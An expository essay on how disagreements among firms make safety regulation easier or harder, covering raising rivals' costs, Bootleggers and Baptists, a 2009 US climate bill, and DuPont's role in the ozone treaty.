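# Corporate rivalry and the power of governments to set safety rules for new technologies

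## What does it mean to say that a divided industry is easier to regulate?

Governments that want to set safety rules for a technology usually face opposition from the companies that make or use it. Political scientists have long disagreed about how much power that opposition has. Some argue that governments have more room to act when companies disagree with each other about a proposed rule, which often happens because the rule would cost some companies more than others. They call this disagreement business conflict. Researchers first used the idea to explain trade policy and later applied it to environmental treaties. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence, whose leading developers have taken opposite sides over safety laws.

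To say that a divided industry is easier to regulate is to claim that a government's task gets easier when a leading firm stops fighting a rule that its competitors still fight. The standard example comes from the 1980s. Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals common in refrigerators, foams and aerosols, stood together against international limits while evidence grew that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer, said it would support an international cap on the growth of emissions. Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that the company "single-handedly destroyed the hitherto united corporate front". Some competitors, such as Atochem of France, opposed a treaty until the talks ended. Governments still concluded one, the Montreal Protocol, in September 1987, though whether they needed DuPont's help is a separate question.

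The Montreal Protocol was only the start of a regime, the scholarly term for the treaties, laws, standards and institutions that govern one problem or technology. The 1987 text limited CFCs but left out a related group of chemicals that manufacturers were preparing as substitutes, and governments revised it several times up to 1995. Firms that lose the argument over a treaty's first version can therefore still influence much of what follows.

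### Three views of business power

Pluralists see business as one interest group among many. *The new political science of corporate power* (Vogel, 1987) describes their view that companies have no advantage in competing for influence that other groups cannot match, and that corporate power rises and falls with public opinion, the state of the economy and the political skill of particular firms. On this view, a split in an industry is ordinary politics, and it matters because it moves money and lobbyists from one side to the other.

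Structuralists think this picture misses the main source of business influence. Governments depend on investment, jobs and growth, and private companies decide how much of each to supply. A minister drafting a rule will worry about factory closures before any lobbyist calls. This influence, which firms have without lobbying, is called structural power. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1982 that firms have it partly because politicians fear the blame if the economy collapses and so put the concerns of business first, and *The Political Role of Business Leaders* (Hersh, 2023) restates his argument. A strict structuralist would expect a quarrel among firms to change little, since the government needs investment just as much after the quarrel as before.

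Neo-pluralists accept that business is privileged but deny that it is normally united. The idea of privilege comes from Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977), where he wrote that "businessmen occupy a privileged position" in liberal democracies, because a government cannot order companies to invest and has to induce them. Falkner (2009), in *Business and Global Climate Governance*, treats that book as the foundation of neo-pluralism, though he notes that Lindblom did not cover international politics or the rise of environmental movements as a counterweight to business. For Falkner, whether business is united has to be established case by case. Firms unite fairly easily when an issue affects them all alike, but with much more difficulty when it does not.

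*Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987) disputes Lindblom's view that business holds a privileged position. It argues that he exaggerated how much the economy depends on investment decisions and underrated politicians' means of steering them. Business people are also not the only ones who want inducements to do their jobs. A neo-pluralist such as Falkner can accept much of this, because he also asks for evidence of structural power in each case.

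The claim that a divided industry is easier to regulate concerns the firms that a particular rule would affect. Scholars separately dispute whether American business as a whole is divided. In *Power without Efficacy*, Mizruchi (2007) argues that the leaders of large American corporations once acted together on national questions, but that each firm now lobbies for itself. The sociologist G. William Domhoff sets out the contrary view that the corporate elite has been at least as unified since 1980 as it was before, and points to the policy goals it has achieved. The firms affected by a rule may agree completely about it even if American business as a whole is divided.

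### Where the account came from

The idea that firms' disagreements explain policy began in the study of trade. In 1988 Jeffry Frieden and Helen Milner, working separately, used divisions within American business to explain why its support swung between free trade and protection. Other scholars extended the approach to foreign policy in general. David Skidmore reviewed this work in 1995. A 1996 volume on business and the state included Skidmore-Hess (1996), *Business Conflict and Theories of State*, and an essay by Gregory Nowell, whom Falkner cites for the term "business conflict". Most of these writers wanted to know why a state, usually the United States, behaved as it did abroad, and did not study safety rules.

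Falkner brought the idea to environmental politics, first in a 2001 chapter, *Business conflict and US international environmental policy*, and then in a book, *Business power and conflict in international environmental politics* (2008). The book sets out the neo-pluralist theory and applies it to ozone, climate change and agricultural biotechnology. It combines two arguments that had mostly been made separately, that business has a privileged position and that it is often divided, and uses them to explain international rules, whereas earlier authors had explained the policy of a single country. It also gives more weight to campaign groups, which can exploit a division among firms or help to create one.

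His work on ozone added the idea of technological power, which is the influence firms have because they decide which technologies to develop and so shape what regulators think is feasible. It is closely related to structural power, but a split among firms can weaken it much more directly.

### From an unequal rule to an adopted one

Written out in full, the argument has six steps.

1. A rule affects firms unequally. Most regulations aim at particular products or processes, so they burden some companies, spare others and now and then create a market for a third group. Young and Pagliari (2017), in *Capital united*, observe that rules of this targeted kind put pressure on business unity, because the costs are uneven and each firm has reason to leave the lobbying to somebody else.

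2. Some firms leave the common front. Unequal costs alone will not bring this about. Managers have to notice that the rule would suit them better than it suits their competitors, and then build a political strategy on it. Large companies also try to keep their differences with each other small. Falkner accordingly treats conflict as latent until something brings it into the open, and political pressure and public protest are among the things that do.

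3. The claim that the rule is impossible loses credibility. Officials often cannot tell for themselves whether an industry could manage without a certain chemical. While every producer gives the same answer, they have little to set against it. A competitor with the same expertise who gives a different answer changes their position at once. Falkner reports this effect in the climate talks of the 1990s, where the first defections put an end to the claim that a united business world considered large cuts in emissions unachievable.

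4. Officials and campaigners gain an ally. The firm can supply technical information and lobby on their side, and politicians can point to it when opponents call the rule an attack on business.

5. The remaining opponents start bargaining over terms. Once they expect a rule of some kind, refusing to discuss it means leaving the details to their rivals. They ask for later deadlines or exemptions instead.

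6. A rule passes.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is less secure than it looks. A firm that says it can comply has shown only that it can do so itself. It may have a patent or years of research that its competitors lack, so the rule could still be unworkable for them. Officials who treat one company's confidence as a fact about the whole industry are still relying on a source with a stake in the rule.

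The steps also don't have to come in this order. According to Falkner, Atochem opposed the ozone treaty until governments signed it, then accepted it somewhat grudgingly. So a government can apparently skip the fifth step if it has enough support without the companies that still object.

Which companies defect also matters a great deal. Renewable energy firms and insurers both wanted action on climate change in the 1990s, but the renewable firms were too small to have much influence, and Falkner describes the insurers' lobbying as naive and inexperienced. DuPont, by contrast, led its market and knew as much about the chemistry as anyone. Counting the companies that have changed sides is not very informative if none of them has that kind of market position and expertise.

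### Adopting a rule and enforcing it

"Easier to regulate" can mean two things. A government has political capacity when it can adopt a rule despite organised opposition. It has administrative capacity when it can design a rule, enforce it and check whether firms obey it, which requires expertise, information and legal powers. The six steps end with adoption, so a split among firms directly affects only political capacity and does not itself give the government more inspectors.

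American regulation after 1970 shows that a government can keep a law while losing much of its ability to enforce it. President Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency over the objections of many leading corporations. Federal staff overseeing business regulation grew from about 10,000 in 1970 to 52,000 in 1975, according to figures that Hersh takes from Vogel. For a few years, the government's ability to make rules and its ability to enforce them both grew. In the 1980s companies failed to get the Clean Air Act repealed, but Mizruchi recounts that enforcement at both agencies "crawled to a standstill" under President Reagan.

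In the ozone case, governments had adopted a treaty that required substitutes for CFCs, but Falkner finds that they never seriously considered setting up their own research programmes to find them. Chemical companies did that work and also supplied most of what negotiators knew about how fast CFCs could be phased out. A friendly firm can make up for some of what a government lacks by providing laboratories and data. But the government then depends on a firm with products to sell to judge what is feasible.

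### What would count against the claim

Falkner argues that whether a latent division turns into open conflict, and whether that conflict changes anything, depends on the relative strength of the firms involved and on other circumstances. He calls it "misplaced economic determinism" to think that a split must lead to new policy. This caution is sensible, but it makes his account hard to refute, because nearly any outcome will fit a theory that allows for circumstances. A testable version would be that, given similar problems and similar public attention, governments adopt binding rules more often, or sooner, when important firms support them than when the industry is united against them.

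The claim that a divided industry is easier to regulate describes a tendency, so individual exceptions do not disprove it. During the talks on the 1992 climate convention, hardly any major company spoke up for limits on emissions, yet governments concluded a treaty, although it had no binding targets. By July 1997 the oil industry had visibly split, yet the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from commitments. The Senate vote is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the split had reached the industry with the most to lose.

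*American Business and Political Power* (Smith, 2000), a systematic study of American lawmaking since the Second World War, poses a more serious challenge. Smith found that business loses legislative battles, even when united, unless the public is on its side. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media coverage, so voters hear about them and representatives become more responsive to their constituents. If Smith is right, unity helps business much less than the argument from division assumes, and governments should gain less from dividing companies.

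Smith's finding does not settle the matter, because it concerns issues on which business in general is united. A technical standard for a single industry seldom makes the news, and agreement among the few firms that understand the subject could still decide the outcome. A defection could still end that agreement. The study does rule out the simple claim that business wins when it is united and loses when it is divided. It also suggests a competing explanation for the successful cases, in which public alarm may push some firms to change sides and push legislators to act, without the firms' shift having much influence on the legislators.

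Even the link between unity and power is less certain than it sounds. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1958 that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful, and most later writers accepted this. Mizruchi points out that the evidence is mixed, and that winning can divide a group because its members no longer need each other once they have what they wanted. An industry may therefore be divided because nothing threatens it. If firms quarrel when there is no serious proposal to regulate them, we can infer little about how they would behave if a government produced one.

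The claim would also fail if companies changed sides only after concluding that a rule was coming. In that case, the government would already have been strong enough to act, and its strength would have caused the split.

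## Why do firms in the same industry want different rules?

The same rule can cost firms in an industry very different amounts. If a government orders all factories to cut emissions by the same percentage, a company with new machinery may have to change very little, while a competitor with old machinery has to rebuild. The company with new machinery may even be better off, because its competitor now has to charge more or produce less.

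Regulators often write uniform rules of this kind, and *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why. Yandle, an economist who began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976, had assumed that officials chose expensive rules by mistake. He came to think that they preferred a simple rule for everyone because it left them fewer decisions to get wrong and was easier to enforce. One such rule made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have achieved the same reduction much more cheaply.

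### Three lines of division

Falkner describes three divisions that environmental rules tend to create among firms. They overlap, and a company can be on the winning side of one and the losing side of another.

International firms often want different rules from national ones. A company that sells in many countries would rather meet one standard than a different one in each, and an international rule also raises costs for competitors in countries with lax laws. In the ozone case, the globalised chemical industry supported international limits well before many of the domestic industries that used its products did.

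In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, Vogel argued that free trade often strengthens rules, contrary to the common fear that countries will relax them to attract business. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to build to that market's standard, and once it has paid to do so, it gains if other governments demand the same of its competitors. Vogel named the result the California effect. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, an essay that grew out of the book, describes it as a race towards stringency. The argument works best for standards that the product itself has to meet, because customs officers can turn away a car that fails an emissions test but can't tell from a steel bar how much carbon the mill emitted.

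That limit matters for climate rules, most of which concern how firms produce things. Genovese (2019) argues that heavy polluters in sectors with a lot of trade may be less able to absorb climate regulation, which makes them more sensitive to it. International firms can therefore disagree about regulation. A multinational that faces many sets of rules may want a common one, while an exporter may oppose any rule if its foreign competitors face none.

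Technological leaders and laggards in the same market also want different rules. If the leader can comply more cheaply, a stricter rule gives it an advantage over its rivals. DuPont, for example, expected an advantage in selling substitutes for CFCs, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997).

Some economists think that regulation can create such leaders. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, argue that well-designed standards push companies to innovate in ways that offset part of the cost of complying, and that most studies overestimate that cost because they ignore these offsets. Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied that the offsets are tiny. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports their figures for the United States in 1992, when spending on pollution control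 was $102 billion and the estimated offsets were less than $2 billion. If those numbers are roughly right, regulation does not pay for itself across the economy, but a few companies with large offsets are enough to split an industry, even if the rest have none.

The third division is between firms at different points in the supply chain. Retailers may want stricter standards to keep their customers' trust, while their suppliers pay for the changes and get none of the credit. Falkner gives the example of genetically modified food. European supermarkets were the first to stop selling it, although biotechnology companies and North American agricultural exporters objected.

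### Raising rivals' costs

A firm may want a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, trace the idea to Oliver Williamson, who wrote in 1968 about wage bargaining in American mining. An industry-wide wage agreement could hurt large firms that relied on machines less than small firms that relied on labour, so the large firms had a reason to accept higher wages.

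Salop and Scheffman published the first formal model in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). They were writing about competition law and compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a dominant firm sells at a loss to drive others out of the market. Predatory pricing is expensive because the dominant firm sells more than its victims and so loses money faster. It also pays off only if the victims leave and the firm can then recover its losses. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business, because rivals with higher costs produce less. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as one method, since a standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

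In a simple example, two firms make an identical product, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit, given what the other produces. Each makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns a profit of 400.

Now suppose a safety rule adds 5 to the unit cost of one firm, the leader, and 20 to that of the other, the laggard. The laggard makes less on every unit, so it cuts output from 20 to about 8. That pushes up the price, and the leader produces a little more. The leader's profit rises to about 544, while the laggard's falls to about 69. If the rule had added 15 to both firms' unit costs, each would have earned 225.

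| | Unit costs (leader, laggard) | Outputs (leader, laggard) | Price | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 40, 40 | 20, 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Rule adds 5 and 20 | 45, 60 | 23.3, 8.3 | 68.3 | 544 | 69 | 614 |
| Rule adds 15 to both | 55, 55 | 15, 15 | 70 | 225 | 225 | 450 |

The leader does not gain every time its costs rise by less than the laggard's. To see when it does, write q₁ and q₂ for the outputs of the leader and the laggard, and c₁ and c₂ for their unit costs. The leader's profit is

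q₁ × (100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁).

Its best output, given the laggard's, is q₁ = (100 − c₁ − q₂) / 2, and the laggard's best output has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3.

At that output the leader's margin on each unit also equals q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared and rises only when output does. If the rule adds d₁ to the leader's cost and d₂ to the laggard's, the leader's output changes by (d₂ − 2d₁) / 3. The leader's profit therefore rises only if d₂ is more than twice d₁.

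A firm can therefore be better placed than its competitor and still have good reason to oppose the rule. If the rule added 10 to the leader's unit cost and 15 to the laggard's, the leader's profit would fall from 400 to about 336. When the leader does gain, its competitor and customers lose. In the earlier example, the laggard loses more than twice what the leader gains, total profit falls from 800 to 614, and customers pay 68.3 instead of 60, so fewer of them can buy the product. The price always rises, by a third of the sum of the two cost increases. Total profit usually falls, but it would rise if the rule cost the leader nothing and the laggard more than 24 a unit, because the leader would then be close to a monopoly.

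In *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), the political scientist Kennard derives the same condition in a model of climate regulation and extends it to larger markets. The factor of two applies only to a market with two firms. When ten firms compete and the rule covers all of them, a firm gains if its competitors' costs rise on average by more than ten ninths of its own increase, a much lower threshold. Foreign competitors outside the rule raise the threshold. With two regulated firms and one unregulated importer, the leader gains only if the laggard's cost increase is more than three times its own.

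The results also depend on the kind of cost. A yearly audit fee doesn't change the cost of producing an extra unit, so in this model it would affect prices and outputs only if it drove a firm out of the market or kept a new one from entering. Safety tests for AI developers raise the same concern. Salop and Scheffman add that even equal cost increases can raise an industry's profits if newcomers can't easily enter, buyers don't cut back much, and the cost of producing an extra unit rises by more than the average cost. When a whole industry supports a rule, its firms may therefore expect their customers to pay for it.

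### Evidence from a climate bill

Kennard tested the idea on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 but stalled in the Senate. The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit.

Aluminium producers, which use a lot of electricity, split over the bill. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70% of its smelting, and it was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter, in Missouri, and bought power from a utility that generated almost all its electricity from coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it became law.

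To test whether this pattern was general, Kennard identified 8,216 publicly traded American companies in 276 industries, though gaps in the data reduced the samples in her main tests to 2,722 and 531. She counted a company as a supporter if it both reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. Since she could not observe what the bill would cost each company, she used location as a substitute. She measured the share of a company's competitors in postal areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity, and the share in areas with coal reserves.

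Companies were more likely to lobby for the bill when more of their competitors were in coal areas. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure was associated with a rise of about 70% in the probability of supportive lobbying, from a base rate of 0.8% to roughly 1.4%. The great majority of companies did not lobby for the bill, whatever their competitors' costs. The study is much better evidence about what distinguishes the few supporters than about how common such support is.

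A company's own location in a coal area made no statistically significant difference. Kennard reads this as evidence that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. It could also be a measurement problem, because a postal area is a crude guide to one company's costs, and an average over many competitors is less noisy. She describes her estimates as purely correlational, and companies whose competitors cluster in coal regions may well differ from others in ways she did not measure.

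Stock prices provide some independent support for this. After the House vote, manufacturers' shares did worse on average than expected from their earlier relationship to the market. But in many industries a minority of firms did better than expected, so investors apparently thought the bill would benefit some of them.

In Kennard's model, a government that tries to win over the laggard by helping it comply sometimes ends up with a weaker rule than if it had not helped. The help lowers the average cost of the rule, which should make it easier to adopt, but it also narrows the gap between the firms and so weakens the leader's reason to lobby for the rule. In the two-firm example, a subsidy that cut the laggard's extra cost from 20 to 10 would eliminate the leader's gain.

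She also disputes the usual explanation that multinationals support climate rules because they want the same rules everywhere. A multinational that makes its components abroad avoids the domestic rule for that part of its production, while competitors that buy components at home pay more, so it would gain from rules that differ between countries. In her data, multinationals that made final goods were more likely to lobby for the bill than those at other stages of production, which fits her account. A government negotiating a global standard may therefore not be able to count on such a company's support.

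### Bootleggers and Baptists

Raising rivals' costs explains why a firm would want a rule, but few politicians would vote for a law whose stated purpose was to help one aluminium producer beat another. Yandle's essay suggests how such firms get the rules they want. In parts of the United States, laws closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also supported them because they shut down legal competitors. Yandle noticed something similar in his government job, where industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules.

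The Baptists in this story give politicians a reason they can defend in public, and the bootleggers contribute money and organisation. The Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists* recounts Yandle's later conclusion that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. Maxwell and Briscoe similarly describe the alliance between DuPont and environmental groups as one of "the green and the greedy".

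The two groups support the same law for different reasons. Baptists want people to drink less, while bootleggers want people to drink just as much but buy their alcohol illegally. If the police seriously pursued illegal sales, the alliance would end. Campaigners who work with a company on a safety rule can expect the same trouble over any provision that would affect the company as much as its competitors.

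Yandle's story is also easy to overuse. Almost every regulation benefits some business, so anyone who looks for a bootlegger after a law passes will usually find one. To show that the business influenced the rule, a researcher would need evidence that it lobbied for the rule and that the lobbying affected the outcome.

### Opposing, supporting and hedging

A firm's political strategy depends on both its costs and what it expects the government to do. In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) argues that a firm that expects to lose from a rule will oppose it if the pressure for regulation seems weak. If the pressure seems strong, the firm will hedge by promoting a cheaper version to avoid a more expensive one. Hedging is a form of strategic support, which means backing an unwanted rule because some rule is expected and the alternative looks worse. A firm that expects to gain will support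 the rule if regulation is a real prospect and otherwise stay out of the debate. Meckling developed this scheme by studying the European Union's emissions trading system, and he thinks hedging is becoming more common.

A company may publicly favour regulation because it expects to profit from it or because it is hedging against a stricter rule. These motives are hard to tell apart until the threat of a stricter rule disappears. A hedging firm should then go back to opposing regulation, while one that expects to profit should keep asking for it.

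Vormedal, Gulbrandsen and Skjærseth (2020), in *Big Oil and Climate Regulation*, used this sort of reasoning to explain why ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips came to advocate a carbon price. In 2017 the Trump administration was dismantling climate policy, so the companies had little federal regulation to hedge against. Yet Exxon and ConocoPhillips joined Shell and BP in helping to found a group that campaigned for a federal carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. Vormedal and colleagues point out that the oil companies had invested heavily in natural gas, which burns more cleanly than coal. On their account, the companies backed a moderate carbon price because it would raise coal producers' costs and shift customers from coal to gas.

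Their argument is plausible, but the carbon tax plan gives some reason for doubt. It would have replaced all federal regulation of carbon from stationary sources such as power stations. A company that expected a less friendly president within a few years might have found that attractive even if it owned no gas. Companies could also have supported the plan for both reasons.

### What the model leaves out

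The two-firm model leaves out reputation. It assumes that buyers will pay the same with or without the rule. But a supermarket may back strict food standards because it thinks they will make shoppers trust it more. If a rule raises demand enough, every firm can gain. In the example, a rule that added 15 to both firms' costs would benefit both if it also made buyers willing to pay over 15 more for each unit.

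To protect its reputation among other companies, a firm may oppose a rule that would benefit it. *Breaking Ranks*, a 2025 study of business divisions over climate policy, argues that pressure from fellow members of a business coalition can lead a firm into "strategic opposition". Companies in the same trade association work together on many issues, so one that would gain from a climate rule may decide that supporting it isn't worth a quarrel with its partners. A model that assumes firms support the rules they gain from would wrongly count such a company as a supporter.

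Liability can also affect which rules a company wants. A company that expects lawsuits over its products may accept an expensive rule in return for legal protection. The original carbon tax plan backed by Exxon and other companies included a waiver that would have shielded companies from claims over their past emissions, though the plan's sponsors removed it in 2019. For a large emitter, that protection could have been worth more than any customers it gained from coal companies because of the tax.

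The model also assumes that managers know what a rule will cost them and their competitors. Managers at Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, did not know this when the company opposed a renewable energy standard that the state's voters approved in 2004. After the standard took effect, they discovered that Xcel could comply with little effort, while the rule was a much greater burden on its biggest competitors, who ran older and less efficient gas plants. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter standard. A government that surveyed the industry in 2004 would have counted Xcel as an opponent, even though the standard gave it an advantage over its competitors.

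Finally, the model doesn't measure whether the rule makes anyone safer. The leader would earn the same 544 from a rule that prevented deaths as from one that required useless paperwork, as long as the costs were the same. The rule in the example might do some good indirectly, since the laggard's share of output falls from half to about a quarter. That would reduce harm if the laggard's costs were higher because its product was more dangerous, but would achieve very little if they were higher only because the laggard was small or had older equipment. The advantage can even go to the dirtier producers. Vormedal and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, which found that the US Clean Air Act favoured producers of high-sulphur coal and put disproportionate costs on producers of low-sulphur coal.

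## Did DuPont's change of position make the ozone treaty possible?

DuPont's support made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate, but nobody has shown that governments needed it to reach a deal. The company's influence is clearer after 1987, when governments strengthened the treaty from halving CFC production to ending it. By then DuPont had a large interest in CFC substitutes, and it lobbied to protect them.

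### From denial to a production cap

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, published a theory that CFCs that escape into the air drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and eye damage.

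DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In June 1975 it placed a newspaper advertisement promising to stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a threat to health. About two weeks later a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the theory that CFCs deplete ozone "a science fiction tale". Both statements appear in *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace account of the company's conduct. DuPont also asked Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans.

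Consumers reacted before regulators did, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other large brands followed, and federal agencies then moved to end nonessential aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for spray cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost about 20% of the global market as a result. The factories that had supplied the aerosol trade had spare capacity, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

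When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to also regulate other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The Alliance soon had little to oppose, because the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner, but it now stopped funding the work. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes cost more, so customers would not buy them while CFCs were available.

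In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Models had predicted a gradual loss, and researchers disagreed about whether industrial chlorine or a natural process was responsible. The politics changed before they settled the question, and by 1986 EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

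That June, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the evidence using the latest production figures. Demand from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol sales, and continued growth led to significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September 1986 DuPont said publicly that it would support international limits.

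### Did DuPont act alone?

Maxwell and Briscoe's account differs from that of Falkner, who credits DuPont alone with breaking the industry's united front. They say DuPont worked through the Alliance to persuade its customers, and waited for the Alliance to announce support for international limits before revealing its own change of position. *The Green Spiral* (Kelsey 2014), a dissertation comparing the ozone and climate negotiations, cites the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, who also thought that the Alliance's statement had broken the united front between American and European industry.

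The two versions conflict less than they seem to. DuPont had helped to found the Alliance and was lobbying inside it, so it could have led the change even though the Alliance spoke first. Maxwell and Briscoe know more about the sequence of events, probably because they interviewed DuPont officials, though those officials had an obvious interest in how the story was told.

The order of events still affects what we can learn from the case. If DuPont acted alone, the lesson is about one powerful company. If the Alliance moved first, the main division was between American firms, which had already lost their aerosol business to regulation, and European firms, which had not. An international rule would put similar limits on the European firms. On this reading, the US government had unintentionally helped create this division years earlier by regulating at home.

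European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough with substitutes. They reluctantly accepted the case for limits, but only limits loose enough to let output keep growing.

### What DuPont stood to gain

CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, and their profit margins were below average, so the company was not risking much. DuPont expected substitutes to sell at five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. At five times the price, revenue would rise if the company kept more than a fifth of its old volume, and at ten times, more than a tenth. The substitutes were expensive to make, which would reduce profits but also kept competitors out. Each new chemical needed complicated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, which few companies could supply.

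The chemical was a small part of what a refrigerator cost, so customers had less reason to resist than one might expect from the prices. They worried more about having to scrap equipment early. Unlike the leader in the two-firm example, DuPont could profit without hurting ICI. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the large producers as joint winners and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers.

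This doesn't mean that DuPont wanted regulation from the start. Falkner calls the treaty a second-best outcome for producers, who had fought controls for more than ten years and then paid heavily to convert. DuPont had abandoned its substitutes when the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, which is hard to explain if it already saw a profitable market that only needed a government to open it. Its position in 1986 looks more like strategic support. Its preferences changed after it invested in new plants, and in 1991 its executives were urging EPA to speed up the phase-out.

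### From a 50% cut to a phase-out

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve production of the main CFCs over roughly a decade. DuPont supported the treaty, although it had said the science justified only a limit on production, with no immediate reduction. The company had also wanted assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

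On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to US senators that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Eleven days later an international panel convened by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by as much as 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

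A DuPont official told Congress that nobody that week had discussed the financial effects. This may be true, but the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay with CFC substitutes. Its managers knew that the panel's findings would bring tighter rules, and the vice-president for external affairs argued that a competitor would take the credit if DuPont hesitated. A manager at ICI said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually go.

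Falkner gives the announcement great weight. The panel had not settled every scientific question, and DuPont could have defended the Montreal terms as a reasonable precaution, as most of its customers continued to do. Once DuPont, the largest producer, said a complete phase-out was possible, governments and other companies found it harder to argue otherwise.

Hoechst, the largest German producer, followed in December 1988, after a parliamentary commission had called for a 95% cut. In April 1989 it set itself a deadline of 1995, and it stopped production in 1994, before any other chemical company. CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover, and Greenpeace had been campaigning against the company since late 1987. Falkner thinks Hoechst's shift encouraged the German government to adopt a strict national plan and press it on the rest of the European Community. Kelsey sees German politics as the driving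 force. She reports that Hoechst's CFC sales fell by 85% in 1987 and 1988, and that Germany began to favour regulation in 1986 without industry's cooperation. The commission called for the cut before Hoechst made its announcement, so Kelsey's account fits the dates better, at least for the first step.

Britain provides better evidence of a producer's influence. Its government, like ICI, had opposed strong controls. In November 1988 ICI asked for tighter international limits. Markus Jachtenfuchs, a political scientist whom Kelsey quotes, observed that the British government softened its position only after ICI had dropped its total opposition to further cuts. France and Atochem held out longer. By March 1989 the European Community had agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and President Bush made a similar promise the next day, provided safe substitutes were available.

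Governments then revised the treaty three times in five years. The dates below are for industrialised countries. HCFCs are chemically similar to CFCs but do less damage to ozone, and producers promoted them as a temporary substitute.

| Meeting | CFCs | HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% cut | No limits |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Voluntary phase-out by 2040, or 2020 if possible |
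| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | First binding limits, with some uses until 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Unchanged | Phase-out by 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment |

The London meeting also created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Those countries wanted access to the new technology as well, but industrialised governments refused to make licensing compulsory, which protected DuPont and the other patent holders.

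### How the customers split

Producers expected to sell substitutes to the same industries that had bought CFCs. Whether they succeeded depended on how much those customers needed them.

European aerosol makers at first planned to switch to HCFC-22, which required few changes to their factories. Then a few firms, including Johnson Wax, chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised this. Their competitors then found it hard to defend HCFCs, and the industry moved together to hydrocarbons, which cost more to install but less to use. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFCs in aerosols by 90%. Falkner argues that this made governments willing to consider tougher limits at the London meeting than they had planned.

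Electronics companies used a different compound, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards. They had called it essential, and their largest customer, the US military, required its use. Chemical firms had warned that it would be especially hard to replace. But cleaning accounted for little of the finished product's cost, and electronics firms were used to changing their processes quickly. In 1988 AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived cleaner would work. Other companies found ways to avoid cleaning the boards at all. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business because customers did not wait for it to invent a replacement.

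Refrigeration and air-conditioning companies, by contrast, increased their use of ozone-depleting chemicals from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 tonnes in 1990. They had long worked closely with the chemical industry and waited for it to provide replacements, first HCFCs and later HFCs, which contain no chlorine.

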